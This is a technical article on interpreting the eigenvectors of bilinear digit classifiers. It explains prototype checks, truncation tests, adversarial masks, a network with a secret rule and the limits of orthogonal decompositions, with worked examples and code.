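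One template per class is also not enough to explain the accuracy of these models. Classification by distance is linear, as shown above, and a linear embedding doesn't change this. Squared overlap with a template that has no negative pixels is nearly the same, because the overlap with an MNIST image is never negative, so squaring it doesn't change which class wins. The bilinear models are about seven percentage points more accurate on MNIST than logistic regression, which is linear. The improvement must come from further directions or from negative regions within a template. The task of matching a target image or its negative is different, because its correct rule is itself a template. Snell and colleagues get good results from distances to class means, but they suggest this is because their embedding is a nonlinear network, which can supply the nonlinearity the task needs.

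### When classes differ in how they vary

Distance to the mean treats all deviations alike. A better rule takes into account that 1s vary a lot in slant and very little in whether they have a loop. If the images of a class follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the logarithm of their probability density is

−½(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)

plus a constant for the class. Quadratic discriminant analysis is the classifier that uses this score. Its class matrix is Q = −½Σ⁻¹. The eigenvectors are the directions along which the class varies, and a direction with variance s² has the eigenvalue −1/(2s²). A variance of 4 gives −0.125, and a variance of 0.25 gives −2. The strongest directions are therefore the ones in which the class varies least, and the mean is again in the linear term.

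The difference between two class matrices is easier to interpret. If classes A and B vary along the same direction with variances s_A² and s_B², the eigenvalue of Q_A − Q_B in that direction is

½(1/s_B² − 1/s_A²).

It is positive when B varies less than A. A strong positive eigenvector for A can therefore show a feature that most images of A lack, as long as the feature is even rarer in images of B. Such a feature would be useful evidence for A without being typical of it.

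An experiment on real digits suggests that low-variance directions matter a great deal. Chu (2026), in *From Dataset Spectral Geometry to Network Weights*, built a classifier without a neural network, using the mean and main directions of variation of each class. For each class, the classifier adds up the image's squared deviations from the mean along these directions, each divided by its variance, and then adds a penalty for the part of the image the directions leave out. It picks the class with the lowest total. With about 48 directions per class, it got 95.0% accuracy on MNIST. Removing the penalty, which covers only low-variance directions, lowered accuracy by more than 13 percentage points.

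Chu also built networks with fixed hidden units and trained only their output weights. On MNIST, hidden units based on the class means alone gave 74.5% accuracy, units based on each class's directions of variation gave 97.0%, and the same number of random units gave 89.6%. The network based on means presumably had far fewer hidden units, which could partly explain its lower accuracy.

The Gaussian model also suggests why noisy training produces more digit-like eigenvectors. Noise with variance σ² on every pixel adds σ² to the variance in every direction, so very small variances no longer lead to very large eigenvalues. The table uses made-up variances for two directions.

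| Direction | Variance in A | Variance in B | Eigenvalue of Q_A − Q_B, no noise | Eigenvalue with σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few border pixels | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 4,950 | 0.08 |
| Position of a stroke | 4 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.28 |

The border pixels are by far the strongest direction without noise, but adding noise makes the stroke the strongest. In Chu's MNIST data, the standard deviation within a class was about 0.56 at roughly the 24th direction and 0.33 at roughly the 48th. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as is usual, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 would exceed the natural variation in all but the first 30 or so directions, which are mostly broad changes in the shape of the digit. This is consistent with the disappearance of the border artefacts, but it is only a partial explanation because a trained bilinear model is not a Gaussian classifier.

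### Two overlapping templates

A top eigenvector can look like a typical digit even if the classifier stores no typical digit. Suppose a class has two templates of length one,

a = (1, 0) and b = (0.8, 0.6),

and its score is (a·x)² + (b·x)². The templates could be two styles of writing a 3, which overlap strongly (a·b = 0.8). The class matrix is

Q = aaᵀ + bbᵀ = [[1.64, 0.48], [0.48, 0.36]].

Its eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2. The first eigenvector is (3, 1)/√10, or about (0.95, 0.32), in the direction of the average of a and b. The second is (1, −3)/√10, or about (0.32, −0.95), along their difference. The first has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with each template, where 1 means the same direction. The second has a cosine similarity of 0.32 with a and −0.32 with b.

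The decomposition contains a blend that resembles both templates and a weaker picture, partly positive and partly negative, that resembles neither, rather than the templates themselves. The gap in strength between the blend and the other pictures grows with the number of templates. For n templates of length one, with every pair overlapping by c, the top eigenvalue is 1 + (n − 1)c and the other n − 1 nonzero eigenvalues are 1 − c. Ten templates with an overlap of 0.8 give one eigenvalue of 8.2 and nine of 0.2.

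A classifier that stored every training image of a class and added up their squared overlaps with the input would have the class matrix Σ aaᵀ, summed over those images. Its top eigenvector is Eldén's first singular image, which resembles the class mean. Storing one average, two styles or thousands of examples can produce nearly the same top eigenvector, so its appearance doesn't show which of these the classifier uses.

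Orthogonality also limits how many eigenvectors can look like whole digits. *OPAL* (2026), a paper on prototype networks, proves a relevant fact about vectors without negative entries. If two such vectors are at right angles, the products of their matching entries add up to zero. None of the products is negative, so every one of them must be zero, and the two vectors cannot both be positive at the same pixel. Two all-positive pictures of a 3 that share any ink therefore cannot both be eigenvectors of the same pixel-space matrix. At most one of them can be, and any other eigenvector that covers the same pixels must mix positive and negative values. (For pictures mapped back through the embedding, the rule is only approximate.)

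This is one reason the first eigenvector can look like a digit while the later ones do not. The difference may come from the decomposition, so it does not necessarily mean that the classifier uses one prototype and several less meaningful corrections.

### The highest-scoring image

The top eigenvector of a model without biases is the highest-scoring input of its length, but it may not be typical. Berkes and Wiskott suggest that an output far outside the range for ordinary inputs is a sign that the optimal input is atypical. To apply this test to a digit classifier, an analyst can scale the top eigenvector to the length of an average digit image, about 9, and compare its logit with those of real test images.

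The highest-scoring input may not be a possible image, because MNIST pixels cannot be negative. In a two-pixel example, if the top eigenvector is (0.8, −0.6) with eigenvalue 1 and the other eigenvalue is 0, the highest-scoring input of length one is that eigenvector, with a score of 1. The highest-scoring possible image of length one is (1, 0), which scores 0.64.

Biases complicate the test further by adding a linear term. Berkes and Wiskott show that the best input then depends on the length chosen for the input vector. It is close to the linear template for very faint images and to the first eigenvector for very bright ones. They set the length to the average length of the real inputs and find the best input by numerical search.

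Berkes and Wiskott also argue that only the most positive and the most negative eigenvector make sense as pictures on their own, and that the others are better understood as changes to those two. Two earlier studies of natural images had displayed all the eigenvectors of a quadratic model as features and discarded some because they looked unstructured. Berkes and Wiskott object that an unstructured picture can still describe a meaningful change. In one of their examples, adding small amounts of a direction that was hard to interpret by itself made the optimal pattern of stripes curve.

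To see such a change, one can rotate the first eigenvector gradually towards another one, vᵢ, and look at

x(α) = cos α · v₁ + sin α · vᵢ,

which scores λ₁cos²α + λᵢsin²α. Berkes and Wiskott increase the angle α in both directions until the score falls below 80% of its maximum. In the example with two templates, an angle of 18.4° in one direction gives exactly the template a, and the same angle in the other direction gives b. Both score 1.64, or 91% of the maximum. The second eigenvector looks like nothing in particular as a picture, but it describes how to turn one style of 3 into the other.

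The papers on bilinear digit classifiers show the later eigenvectors as separate pictures. Plotting them as changes to the first eigenvector would be easy and might make some of the less intuitive ones easier to name, especially those with positive eigenvalues close to the first eigenvalue.

### Whole digits, partial digits and the digit 1

The evidence from trained models is mixed. In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues found that many of the top eigenvectors for 0, 2, 3 and 6 resembled the full digit, while those for 4 and 5 emphasised parts of the digit. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* shows the top eigenvectors from a closely related network for the digits 1 to 5 and five types of clothing, and describes them as visibly corresponding to their classes.

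Some of the whole digits are probably prominent in the workshop figure because it ranks directions by mean activation. When the ICLR paper ranks them by eigenvalue, a partial picture comes first for 2, and the whole 6 comes only second. The three papers also used different amounts of input noise, which may explain part of the difference. Two-layer models also produce some digit-like pictures, but by a longer calculation.

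All of these judgements were made by eye, and none of the three papers reports how similar the eigenvectors are to class means or linear weights. The prototype reading is weaker for clothing because the top eigenvectors mostly detect edges.

The digit 1 is the clearest case against reading a top eigenvector as a prototype. Pearce and colleagues found that the three images with the strongest response to the digit's first positive eigenvector were all 4s. The first negative eigenvector responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, such as the crossbar of a 4, so they expect it to cancel the response to 4s, but they did not measure this.

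Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose that the positive eigenvector has an eigenvalue of 1 and the negative one has −1.5.

| Image | Overlap with positive eigenvector | Contribution | Overlap with negative eigenvector | Contribution | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical 1 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| A typical 4 | 4 | 16 | 3 | −13.5 | 2.5 |

The 4 gets nearly twice as much from the positive eigenvector as the 1 does, but its final score is much lower. A 4 probably overlaps more because it contains a vertical stroke and usually has more ink than a 1, and the squared overlap isn't adjusted for the total amount of ink. The classifier recognises a 1 by a vertical stroke without a crossbar, so neither eigenvector is a prototype of a 1, even if the positive one looks like it.

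The other positive eigenvectors for 1 do contain 1-like strokes at different slants, sometimes two in one picture.

### How to check for a prototype

Three checks can show whether it is reasonable to call an eigenvector a prototype. All three need labelled images, and the first also needs a linear classifier trained on the same data.

1. **Measure the similarity.** Compute the cosine similarity between the eigenvector's picture and the mean of every class, not just its own. Image pixels are never negative, so all ten class means point in broadly similar directions, and a blurry blob in the middle can have a high cosine with each. Subtracting the average of the ten means first removes most of this problem. Then do the same with the linear weights, after subtracting their average over the classes. Ignore the sign of the cosine. An eigenvector that is closer to the linear weights than to the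 mean is more likely to show a contrast with other classes than a typical digit.

2. **List the images with the strongest response.** Take them from all ten classes together, and also look at the strongest few within each class. Repeat the ranking after scaling every image to the same length, because otherwise bold digits have an advantage over thin ones. If another class leads both lists, the eigenvector responds to a pattern that the two classes share.

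3. **Look for cancellation.** For the images from other classes that respond most strongly, add up the contributions of the negative eigenvectors. If these remove most of the response, describe the positive and negative eigenvectors together.

In code, with one flattened image per row of X, the labels in y, and the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of one class sorted from most negative to most positive:

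```
g = vecs.T @ E                            # one picture per row
means = stack([X[y == c].mean(0) for c in range(10)])
means = means - means.mean(0)             # remove what the classes share
cos = abs(unit(g) @ unit(means).T)        # unit() scales rows to length one
act = lam * (X @ g.T) ** 2                # contributions, images x directions
top = act[:, -1].argsort()[-20:]          # strongest responses to the top direction
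print(cos[-1], y[top])                    # similarity to each class; labels
print(act[top][:, lam < 0].sum(1))        # total from negative directions
```

No published threshold separates a prototype from a partial match. A random direction in 784 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.04 with any fixed image, but two smooth pictures with ink in the middle easily exceed that. Comparing the eigenvector's cosine for its own class with those for the other nine is more informative. A top eigenvector for 3 with a cosine of 0.6 to the centred mean of the 3s and at most 0.2 to the others would be a reasonable candidate for a prototype if 3s also lead the list of responses. The first eigenvector for 1 fails the second check, so "vertical stroke" would be a safer label than "typical 1".

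## Testing whether the top directions carry the computation

An eigenvector that looks like a pen stroke shows that the classifier's weights contain that stroke, but the classifier may not rely on it to label real digits, because hundreds of weaker eigenvectors also add to each logit and could together outweigh the strong ones. Researchers have tested whether classifiers rely on their strong eigenvectors by deleting the weak ones, training a model on a known rule, altering images along chosen directions, and breaking down individual predictions.

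### Keeping only the strongest eigenvectors

For each digit, truncation keeps the k eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues and sets the other eigenvalues to zero. The ten shortened sums then classify the test images. If accuracy hardly changes, the discarded eigenvectors were not needed for most decisions.

In their workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues truncated an MNIST model that had 300 internal dimensions. Keeping only ten eigenvectors per digit, counting both positive and negative ones, reduced accuracy by less than 1%. The truncated classifier uses 100 squared terms instead of 3,000. The drop in accuracy shrank roughly exponentially as they kept more eigenvectors, which they take as support for using eigenvalues to rank importance.

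The ICLR paper repeats the test for six model sizes, from 30 to 1,000 dimensions, with five training runs each. Pearce and colleagues found that keeping only the first few eigenvectors gives very similar accuracy at every size. Ten eigenvectors are a third of those available for each digit in the smallest model but 1% in the largest, so the number a classifier needs seems to depend more on the task than on its width.

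The ICLR paper reports that keeping only a "handful" of eigenvectors lowers accuracy by 0.01%, and cites an appendix as evidence. This number is probably a fraction that was given a percent sign by mistake. The vertical axis of the appendix's plot ends at 0.1%, and 0.01% of MNIST's 10,000 test images is a single image. A drop of 0.01 would be 1%, which is close to the workshop result for ten eigenvectors.

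For a model with 98% accuracy, a drop of one percentage point also means 50% more errors, from 200 test images to 300. The truncated classifier is therefore a good summary of how the full one handles clear digits, but it may be a poor summary for difficult ones.

Even so, about 97% accuracy from ten directions per digit is impressive. Chu's classifier, which took its directions from variation in the images instead of from trained weights, needed about 48 per class to reach 95.0%. The strongest eigenvectors evidently contain information that helps tell digits apart and that a summary of each digit's images lacks.

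Truncation tests the kept eigenvectors only as a group. A different set of vectors could give every image the same score and look nothing like strokes. A good truncation result is therefore evidence that a few dimensions are enough, but not for any particular interpretation of the eigenvectors as pictures.

Two further runs would make the test more informative. One keeps k eigenvectors chosen at random, to show how much the ranking matters. The other deletes the top k and keeps the rest. If the remaining eigenvectors still classified most digits correctly, the top ones would be sufficient for the task, but the classifier would not depend on them. Neither paper reports these runs, although they take only a few lines:

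```
Z = X @ E.T                              # images in the internal space
top  = lambda l, k: abs(l).argsort()[::-1][:k]
rest = lambda l, k: abs(l).argsort()[::-1][k:]
rand = lambda l, k: permutation(len(l))[:k]

def accuracy(choose, k):
    scores = []
    for c in range(10):                  # lam[c], vecs[c] from eigh
        i = choose(lam[c], k)
        scores.append((Z @ vecs[c][:, i]) ** 2 @ lam[c][i])
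    return (stack(scores, 1).argmax(1) == y).mean()

for k in (1, 2, 5, 10, 20):
    print(k, accuracy(top, k), accuracy(rest, k), accuracy(rand, k))
```

### A network with a secret rule

It is hard to check whether an interpretation of a digit classifier is correct, because nobody knows exactly what rule the classifier ought to have learned. Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher, avoided this problem in a public challenge by writing a secret rule that sorts MNIST images into two classes and training a small convolutional network (one that slides learned filters across the image) to apply it. The network classified 95.58% of test images correctly. Contestants had to recover the rule from the network, the MNIST images without their secret labels, and some hints, including a picture of a handwritten 1.

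Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges EIS VII*, began by recording the activations of the 200 neurons in the network's last hidden layer on the dataset. They plotted these activations along their two main directions of variation, which captured about 90% of the variance. The points formed a V, with images in class 0 at the corner and images in class 1 along the two arms.

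Next, for each neuron, they generated an image that strongly activates it. Many of these images looked like a 1 or its negative. The hint image lay at the far end of one arm. The most extreme dataset image on the other arm was a 0, which did not help them. However, the complement of the hint image (one minus its brightness at every pixel) matched that arm.

Trial and error then produced a formula. If t is the hint image, the score of an image x is

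s = x·(t − ½),

and the image belongs to class 0 if s is between −17,305 and −7,762. Otherwise it belongs to class 1. (The numbers are large because pixel brightness in x evidently runs from 0 to 255.) About 17,000 of the 60,000 images are in class 1 because they resemble the 1, and about 14,000 because they resemble its complement. The formula agrees with the network on 96.2% of images.

The score equals the ink that falls on the target minus half of all the ink in the image. An image therefore resembles the complement mostly by having a lot of ink outside the 1, which is why a 0 was at the end of the second arm.

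Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also tested their explanation by disabling neurons. They had identified 48 neurons that detect the 1, 31 that detect its complement and 121 that do nothing useful. Setting the detectors to zero was misleading, because the complement detectors contribute a negative amount even when they detect nothing, and removing that amount pushed almost every image into class 1. They therefore disabled neurons by setting each one to its lowest value in the dataset. On images resembling the complement, disabling the 31 complement detectors reduced agreement with the original labels to chance, while disabling the other 48 had almost no effect. Images resembling the 1 showed the opposite pattern.

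The strictest test was causal scrubbing, which replaces a neuron's activation with its activation on a different image that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. For example, a complement detector could take its value from any image that does not resemble the complement. When all 200 neurons' activations were replaced at once, 93–94% of the network's labels stayed the same, as long as replacements for active detectors came from images with similar scores.

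Truncation has the same problem as zeroing neurons. An eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue never lowers its digit's logit, so its average contribution is above zero, and deleting it lowers that logit on nearly every image. These shifts may cause some of the accuracy lost in truncation. Replacing each discarded term with its average over the training images would remove the average shift, so any remaining loss would come from discarding information about the individual image.

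Casper confirmed that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had found the right rule. The two also worked on a companion challenge, in which a small transformer sorted pairs of numbers into two classes. According to *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, they explained how the transformer worked but argued that recovering the original labeling rule from it was not tractable. So a correct explanation of how a network works does not always reveal the rule used to label its training data.

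### The same rule in one eigenvector

Pearce and colleagues trained a new bilinear classifier on the image task to output True for images that resemble the target or its complement, and False for other images. They decomposed the interaction matrix for the difference between the two logits. One eigenvalue stood out at 0.19, while the strongest negative one was −0.04. The top eigenvector shows the target 1 in blue, with red regions that match its complement.

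A single square is enough because large positive and large negative overlaps both have large squares. For example, a four-pixel target (1, 1, 0, 0) could be paired with the eigenvector (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, with an eigenvalue of 1 and a bias of −0.5 to set the threshold.

| Image | Overlap | Square | Output | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0), the target | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | True |
| (0, 0, 1, 1), the complement | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | True |
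| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | False |
| (1, 1, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 | False |

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's formula also fits this form exactly. The midpoint of their band is −12,533.5 and half its width is 4,771.5, so an image belongs to class 1 when

(s + 12,533.5)² > 4,771.5².

The left side is the square of one template's response plus a constant. A single eigenvector computes this in a model with biases. The convolutional network spread the same calculation over 79 neurons in two groups.

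The weaker eigenvectors of the bilinear model seem to fit accidental details of the training images. The negative one, for example, penalises diagonal structures. Pearce and colleagues found that these weaker eigenvectors disappear with stronger regularisation and that the top eigenvector is enough for the task, although they don't report the accuracy of using it alone.

This is good evidence that the decomposition can recover a rule from weights. Pearce and colleagues needed neither the dataset nor the hint to compute the eigenvector, whereas Heimersheim and Hobbhahn relied on both. But the comparison is not quite fair, because Pearce and colleagues already knew the answer when they looked at the picture, and the rule is one that a bilinear layer can express with a single square. A rule such as "contains a closed loop" would be a harder test, because it depends on how strokes connect rather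 than where the ink is.

They showed that a different model, trained on the same rule as Casper's network, stores the rule in a readable form. They did not decode Casper's network itself, and they state that their method does not work on its architecture. Someone auditing an existing convolutional network would still need an analysis like Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's.

### Changing an image to change its label

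If a classifier uses an eigenvector, adding a suitable pattern to an image should predictably change the label the classifier assigns. Pearce and colleagues built such patterns, called adversarial masks, directly from the weights of MNIST models, without running the models or optimising anything.

The obvious mask for a digit is its top eigenvector, but eigenvectors of different digits overlap. A pattern shaped like the top eigenvector of 3 would probably also activate eigenvectors of 5 and 8. Pearce and colleagues therefore used the pseudoinverse, which generalises the inverse to matrices that are not square. Put the pictures of the chosen eigenvectors in the rows of a matrix G. If no row is a combination of the others, the pseudoinverse is

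G⁺ = Gᵀ(GGᵀ)⁻¹.

Multiplying G by G⁺ gives the identity matrix, so column i of G⁺, the mask for eigenvector i, has an inner product of 1 with eigenvector i and 0 with every other eigenvector in the set. It also has the smallest norm of any pattern with this property. The set consisted of the "top 10 positive" eigenvectors, presumably ten for each digit, since the aim was to avoid activating other digits.

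Suppose two digits have the pictures a = (1, 0) and b = (0.8, 0.6). Adding a to an image raises the image's overlap with a by 1, but also raises its overlap with b by 0.8. Adding the mask for a, which is (1, −4/3), raises the overlap with a by 1 and leaves the overlap with b unchanged. The mask's cosine similarity with a is only 0.6.

The same calculation explains why the mask for 3 does not resemble a 3, although the eigenvector does. The eigenvector's picture, scaled to length one, is the sum of the closest combination of the other pictures and a remainder r. The mask is r/|r|², and its cosine similarity with the picture is |r|. If the combination accounts for 90% of the squared length, the similarity is √0.1, about 0.32. Strokes that a 3 shares with other digits largely disappear from the mask, leaving a pattern that the classifier associates with 3 but a person would not recognise.

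Adding c times the mask to an image whose overlap with the eigenvector is h changes the eigenvector's contribution by

λ(h + c)² − λh² = λ(2hc + c²).

With λ = 0.15 and h = 3, the contribution rises by 2.4 when c = 2 and falls by 1.2 when c = −2, so the effect depends on the sign of the mask.

In a single-layer bilinear model, this change is certain before any experiment. The experiment tests whether the change is large enough to alter how the model labels real images, and whether eigenvectors outside the chosen set cancel it. The negative eigenvectors are outside the set, so the mask can activate them too.

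Pearce and colleagues tested masks made from the top three eigenvectors on a model trained with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.15. The masks lowered accuracy and made the model choose the intended digit more often, and both effects were stronger than with masks whose pixels were randomly rearranged. These eigenvectors therefore influence the classifier's decisions. However, the noise was well below the 0.5 in their standard recipe and reached only 0.3 in their additional examples, so the results may not apply to the models with the most readable pictures.

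Rearranged masks are also a weak baseline, because almost any pattern designed to target the classifier's weights would do better. Rearranging keeps the pixel values but destroys the spatial pattern, which leaves something close to the random noise that the model learned to ignore during training. If |r| is 0.32, the mask's length is about 3.2. A random pattern of that length typically has an overlap of about 3.2/28, or 0.11, with any given unit-length eigenvector, compared with 1 for the real mask.

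A harder test would compare the mask with smooth random patterns of the same length, or with the difference between the average image of a 3 and the average image of the other digits. If that difference changed as many labels as the mask, the eigenvectors would have little advantage over averaging the images.

The most convincing masks are the ones for a model trained without noise. Its eigenvectors have bright values at the border, so Pearce and colleagues built masks that change only pixels on the outer edge, where fewer than 1% of images have any ink. These masks also had a stronger effect than random ones, even though they left the digit in the middle untouched. The eigenvectors had correctly identified a weakness that ordinary test images would hardly ever reveal.

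Removing patterns from images is another way to intervene. Belrose and Rigg did this with an ordinary ReLU network trained on MNIST in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*. They computed a linear approximation of the network, used SVD to find its ten image directions, and removed these from every test image. Removing the four strongest reduced accuracy to below 50%. Removing all ten left accuracy close to chance, although people could still read the digits.

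This is stronger evidence that a classifier depends on its top directions, because removing ten random directions would probably have little effect. Those would contain only about 1.3% of an image's squared length on average. Removing the ten directions in which digits vary most would be a fairer comparison. An equivalent experiment on a bilinear classifier would remove the top eigenvectors from the images and count how many of the classifier's labels stay the same.

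### Accounting for single predictions

An eigenvector decomposition always sums to the exact logits, but an explanation of a single prediction can still be wrong if it attributes the prediction to a few eigenvectors when many others were equally important.

The causes were very different in the two MNIST images that Pearce and colleagues examined. One was a badly drawn 5 that the positive eigenvectors could not separate from a 6 or an 8. The strongest negative eigenvector for 5 subtracted only 0.72 from the logit for 5, while those for the other two digits subtracted 2.09 and 2.51 from theirs.

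For the 2 that the classifier misclassified as a 7, the strongest eigenvector for 7 contributed 4.67, while no eigenvector for 2 contributed more than 1.81. All negative contributions were smaller than 1 in magnitude.

Both explanations are easy to test by removing eigenvectors. Without the negative eigenvectors, the bad 5 should become a near tie between 5, 6 and 8. Without the top eigenvector for 7, the misread 2 should lose most of its resemblance to a 7 and may get the correct label. Pearce and colleagues did not report these tests. Running the first test on all 10,000 test images, with each deleted term replaced by its average, would also show how often the classifier depends on suppression.

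Dooms and colleagues criticise interpretability research for relying on cherry-picked examples, but their own explanation of the house number 3 that resembled a 9 is about a single image. They also describe each feature's importance as its eigenvalue multiplied by its inner product with the image, without squaring the inner product. If they calculated it that way, the importance scores do not add up to the logits, and the features could rank differently than they would with the square.

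These cases suggest explaining a single prediction by sorting the contributions to the difference between the two leading logits and counting how many it takes before the rest can no longer reverse the decision. A short explanation is justified if the count is three, but if it is eighty, the top few pictures are only illustrations, even if each one is easy to recognise.

### Controls for the pictures

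None of these tests shows that the descriptions of the pictures are right. A truncated classifier could be accurate and a mask could be effective even if "top stroke of a 5" poorly described what the eigenvector detects. Checking the descriptions requires other comparisons, which Pearce and colleagues did not report for their digit models.

One comparison is between the trained model and an untrained one. The untrained model's weights are random, so its eigenvectors should look like noise, and any structure in them would have to come from the architecture or the plotting method. This is a quick check on the code, but a trained model will pass it easily.

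Training on shuffled labels is a more demanding control. In a model without an embedding, the gradient of the loss for a hidden unit's template w is a sum over training images,

Σ δ(v·x)x,

where v is the unit's other template and δ measures how much the unit's output should change for that image. Each step of plain gradient descent therefore adds a weighted sum of training images to the template. This happens whatever the labels are, and eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues are combinations of the templates. (AdamW rescales each pixel's step separately, so this is only approximately true of the published models.)

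The eigenvectors could look somewhat like digits even if the classifier learned nothing about digit classes. Training another model on shuffled labels, with the same noise and weight decay, would show how much. Its eigenvalues would probably be small, so it would be important to show them next to the pictures of its eigenvectors. If its top eigenvectors also looked like strokes, the appearance of the original classifier's eigenvectors would be weak evidence about how that classifier tells digits apart.

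The eigenvalues also need a baseline, such as the spectrum of a random symmetric matrix whose entries have the same standard deviation. Pearce and colleagues made this comparison for an output of their language model but did not publish one for MNIST. The eigenvalues of a large random symmetric matrix with d rows and entries of standard deviation τ lie almost entirely between −2τ√d and 2τ√d. The sum of all squared eigenvalues is about d²τ², so an eigenvalue falls outside this range if its square is more than 4/d of that sum. For a class matrix with 512 rows, this is about 0.8%.

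Passing this threshold means only that the direction is stronger than chance would produce in a matrix without structure. An untrained bilinear model's matrix has some structure because it is a sum of products of templates, so the model's starting weights provide a better baseline than the formula.

People who don't know the labels also need to check the descriptions of the pictures. In a simple version, they guess which digit each eigenvector picture belongs to. With 30 pictures, three from each digit, someone guessing at random would get about three right, and seven or more less than 3% of the time. The test could also include pictures from the model with shuffled labels, to see whether people find digits in those too.

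A judge can match an eigenvector to the right digit without understanding what the eigenvector responds to. For example, a judge might correctly assign the first positive eigenvector for 1 to that digit, although 4s activate it most. A better test would give judges only a written description, such as "horizontal stroke at the top", and ask which of two test images produces the larger response. Their success rate would measure how well the description predicts the eigenvector's response. Pairs from the same class would be especially informative, because judges could not succeed by recognising the digit.

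## When the directions mislead, and factorisations that help

Keeping only the ten strongest eigenvectors per digit lowers a digit classifier's accuracy only slightly, so these directions contain most of the information it uses. Pictures of them can still mislead, because eigendecomposition always returns directions at right angles in the coordinates used for the weights, even if the classifier combines strokes that overlap.

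### Patterns that overlap

Two ways of writing a 3 share most of their ink, but the eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix are orthogonal, so an eigendecomposition returns a blend of the two overlapping templates and a difference between them instead of the templates themselves.

Pearce and colleagues expected this to limit their method. In the workshop paper, they write that orthogonality could split a feature among several eigenvectors, or produce an eigenvector that makes sense only together with others that respond to the same images. In the ICLR paper, they expect more trouble when many eigenvalues are large, which is plausible because each eigenvector has to be at right angles to all the others.

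When the directions mislead, the first picture is usually blurry but recognisable, and later pictures show similar strokes side by side in opposite colours. Multiplying two class matrices in both orders provides a check that needs no images. If a single set of orthogonal patterns underlies both classes, Q₁Q₂ equals Q₂Q₁. If the products differ a lot, no such set exists, and at least some of the patterns behind the two classes must overlap.

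### Strengths that nearly tie

The matrix of the two-pixel product x₁x₂ has two singular values of ½. For any angle θ, let

a₁ = (cos θ, sin θ), b₁ = (sin θ, cos θ),

a₂ = (−sin θ, cos θ), b₂ = (cos θ, −sin θ).

Then ½a₁b₁ᵀ + ½a₂b₂ᵀ is the matrix of x₁x₂ for every θ. An angle of 0° gives the two raw pixels, 45° gives their sum and difference, and 20° gives a pair with no particular meaning. All three are valid singular value decompositions. The same is true of any matrix with two equal singular values, because rotating the two a's and the two b's by the same angle leaves the sum unchanged.

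Eigendecomposition tells +½ from −½, but it has the same problem when two eigenvalues of the same sign are equal or nearly equal. Suppose that their gap is g and that a small symmetric change to the matrix adds an entry e linking the two eigenvectors. Within their plane, the eigenvectors turn by

½ arctan(2e/g).

For e = 0.01, the directions turn by 0.6° if the gap is 1 but by 22.5° if the gap is 0.02. A change too small to affect any label can therefore noticeably change both pictures.

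The plane that contains the two eigenvectors is much more stable. If both eigenvalues equal λ, the pair contributes λ times the squared length of the image's projection onto that plane. This contribution doesn't depend on which axes are chosen within the plane. The shared class contrasts can mix in the same way. If the two largest singular values of the whole tensor were close, the contrast between vertical and horizontal digits could blend with the contrast for the top stroke.

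The check is to add a little symmetric noise to the matrix and decompose it again:

```
N = randn(*Q.shape); N = (N + N.T) / 2
N *= 0.01 * norm(Q, 2) / norm(N, 2)     # 1% of the strongest eigenvalue
lam2, vecs2 = eigh(Q + N)
print(abs(vecs[:, -5:].T @ vecs2[:, -5:]).round(2))
```

Ones on the diagonal of the printed table mean that the pictures are stable. A block such as one with rows (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) means that two pictures have mixed with each other, but the plane they span is stable.

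### Two meanings in one picture

The blue and red regions of one eigenvector can each hold a complete pattern. Pearce and colleagues saw this most clearly in the second positive eigenvector for the digit 1, which contains two slants. A caption such as "slanted stroke" would not show that the direction responds to two kinds of image.

They also offer a thought experiment. If every MNIST digit occupied only one quadrant of the image, a single eigenvector would probably contain a separate pattern for each quadrant. The algebra supports this. Let s₁ to s₄ be patterns of length one, each in its own quadrant, and let g be their sum. Then

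(g·x)² = (s₁·x)² + (s₂·x)² + (s₃·x)² + (s₄·x)² + cross terms.

Every cross term multiplies overlaps from two different quadrants, so it is zero on every image in the dataset. One direction that mixes four patterns therefore gives the same logits on these images as four separate directions.

Training may still favour one version. The mixture has a single eigenvalue of 4, while the separate patterns have four eigenvalues of 1. By the earlier formula, the smallest possible sum of squared weights is 3λ^(2/3) per eigenvalue, which gives about 7.6 for the mixture and 12 for the separate patterns, so weight decay favours the mixture. Input noise favours the separate patterns, because it lights all four quadrants at once and gives the mixture's logit four times the variance of theirs.

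An artificial image that contains both s₁ and s₂ would distinguish the two versions. Separate patterns give it a score of 2, while the mixture gives it 4, or 0 if the two patterns have opposite colours. The pictures alone can't show which version the classifier uses, because the decomposition may mix four separate patterns with equal eigenvalues even if the classifier does not.

A simple check for a two-coloured picture is to split the images with the strongest responses by the sign of their overlap with the eigenvector, then average each group. If both averages are clear, the picture shows two patterns. If hardly any image has a strongly negative overlap, ink in the red region only cancels the effect of ink in the blue region.

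Mixed meanings are probably a bigger problem in language models, where each input contains only a few of the possible words. For example, the eigenvector for "swim" that responded to "love to" also responded to phrases about putting on clothes, where "swim" is the start of "swimsuit".

### Units and embeddings

Eigenvectors depend on the units of the input. Take a classifier with the class matrix Q = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], whose top eigenvector weights the two pixels equally. Now suppose that the image file stores the first pixel at half its brightness. To give the same logits, the matrix has to become

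Q′ = [[8, 2], [2, 2]].

Its eigenvalues are about 8.61 and 1.39 instead of 3 and 1. Converted back to the original pixels, the top direction is about (0.86, 0.52) instead of (0.71, 0.71). The two converted directions are no longer at right angles, and their cosine similarity is 0.38. An invertible change of units preserves only how many eigenvalues are positive and how many are negative.

An embedding has a similar effect, so two of the published digit pictures can overlap as images even though their eigenvectors are orthogonal in the model's internal space.

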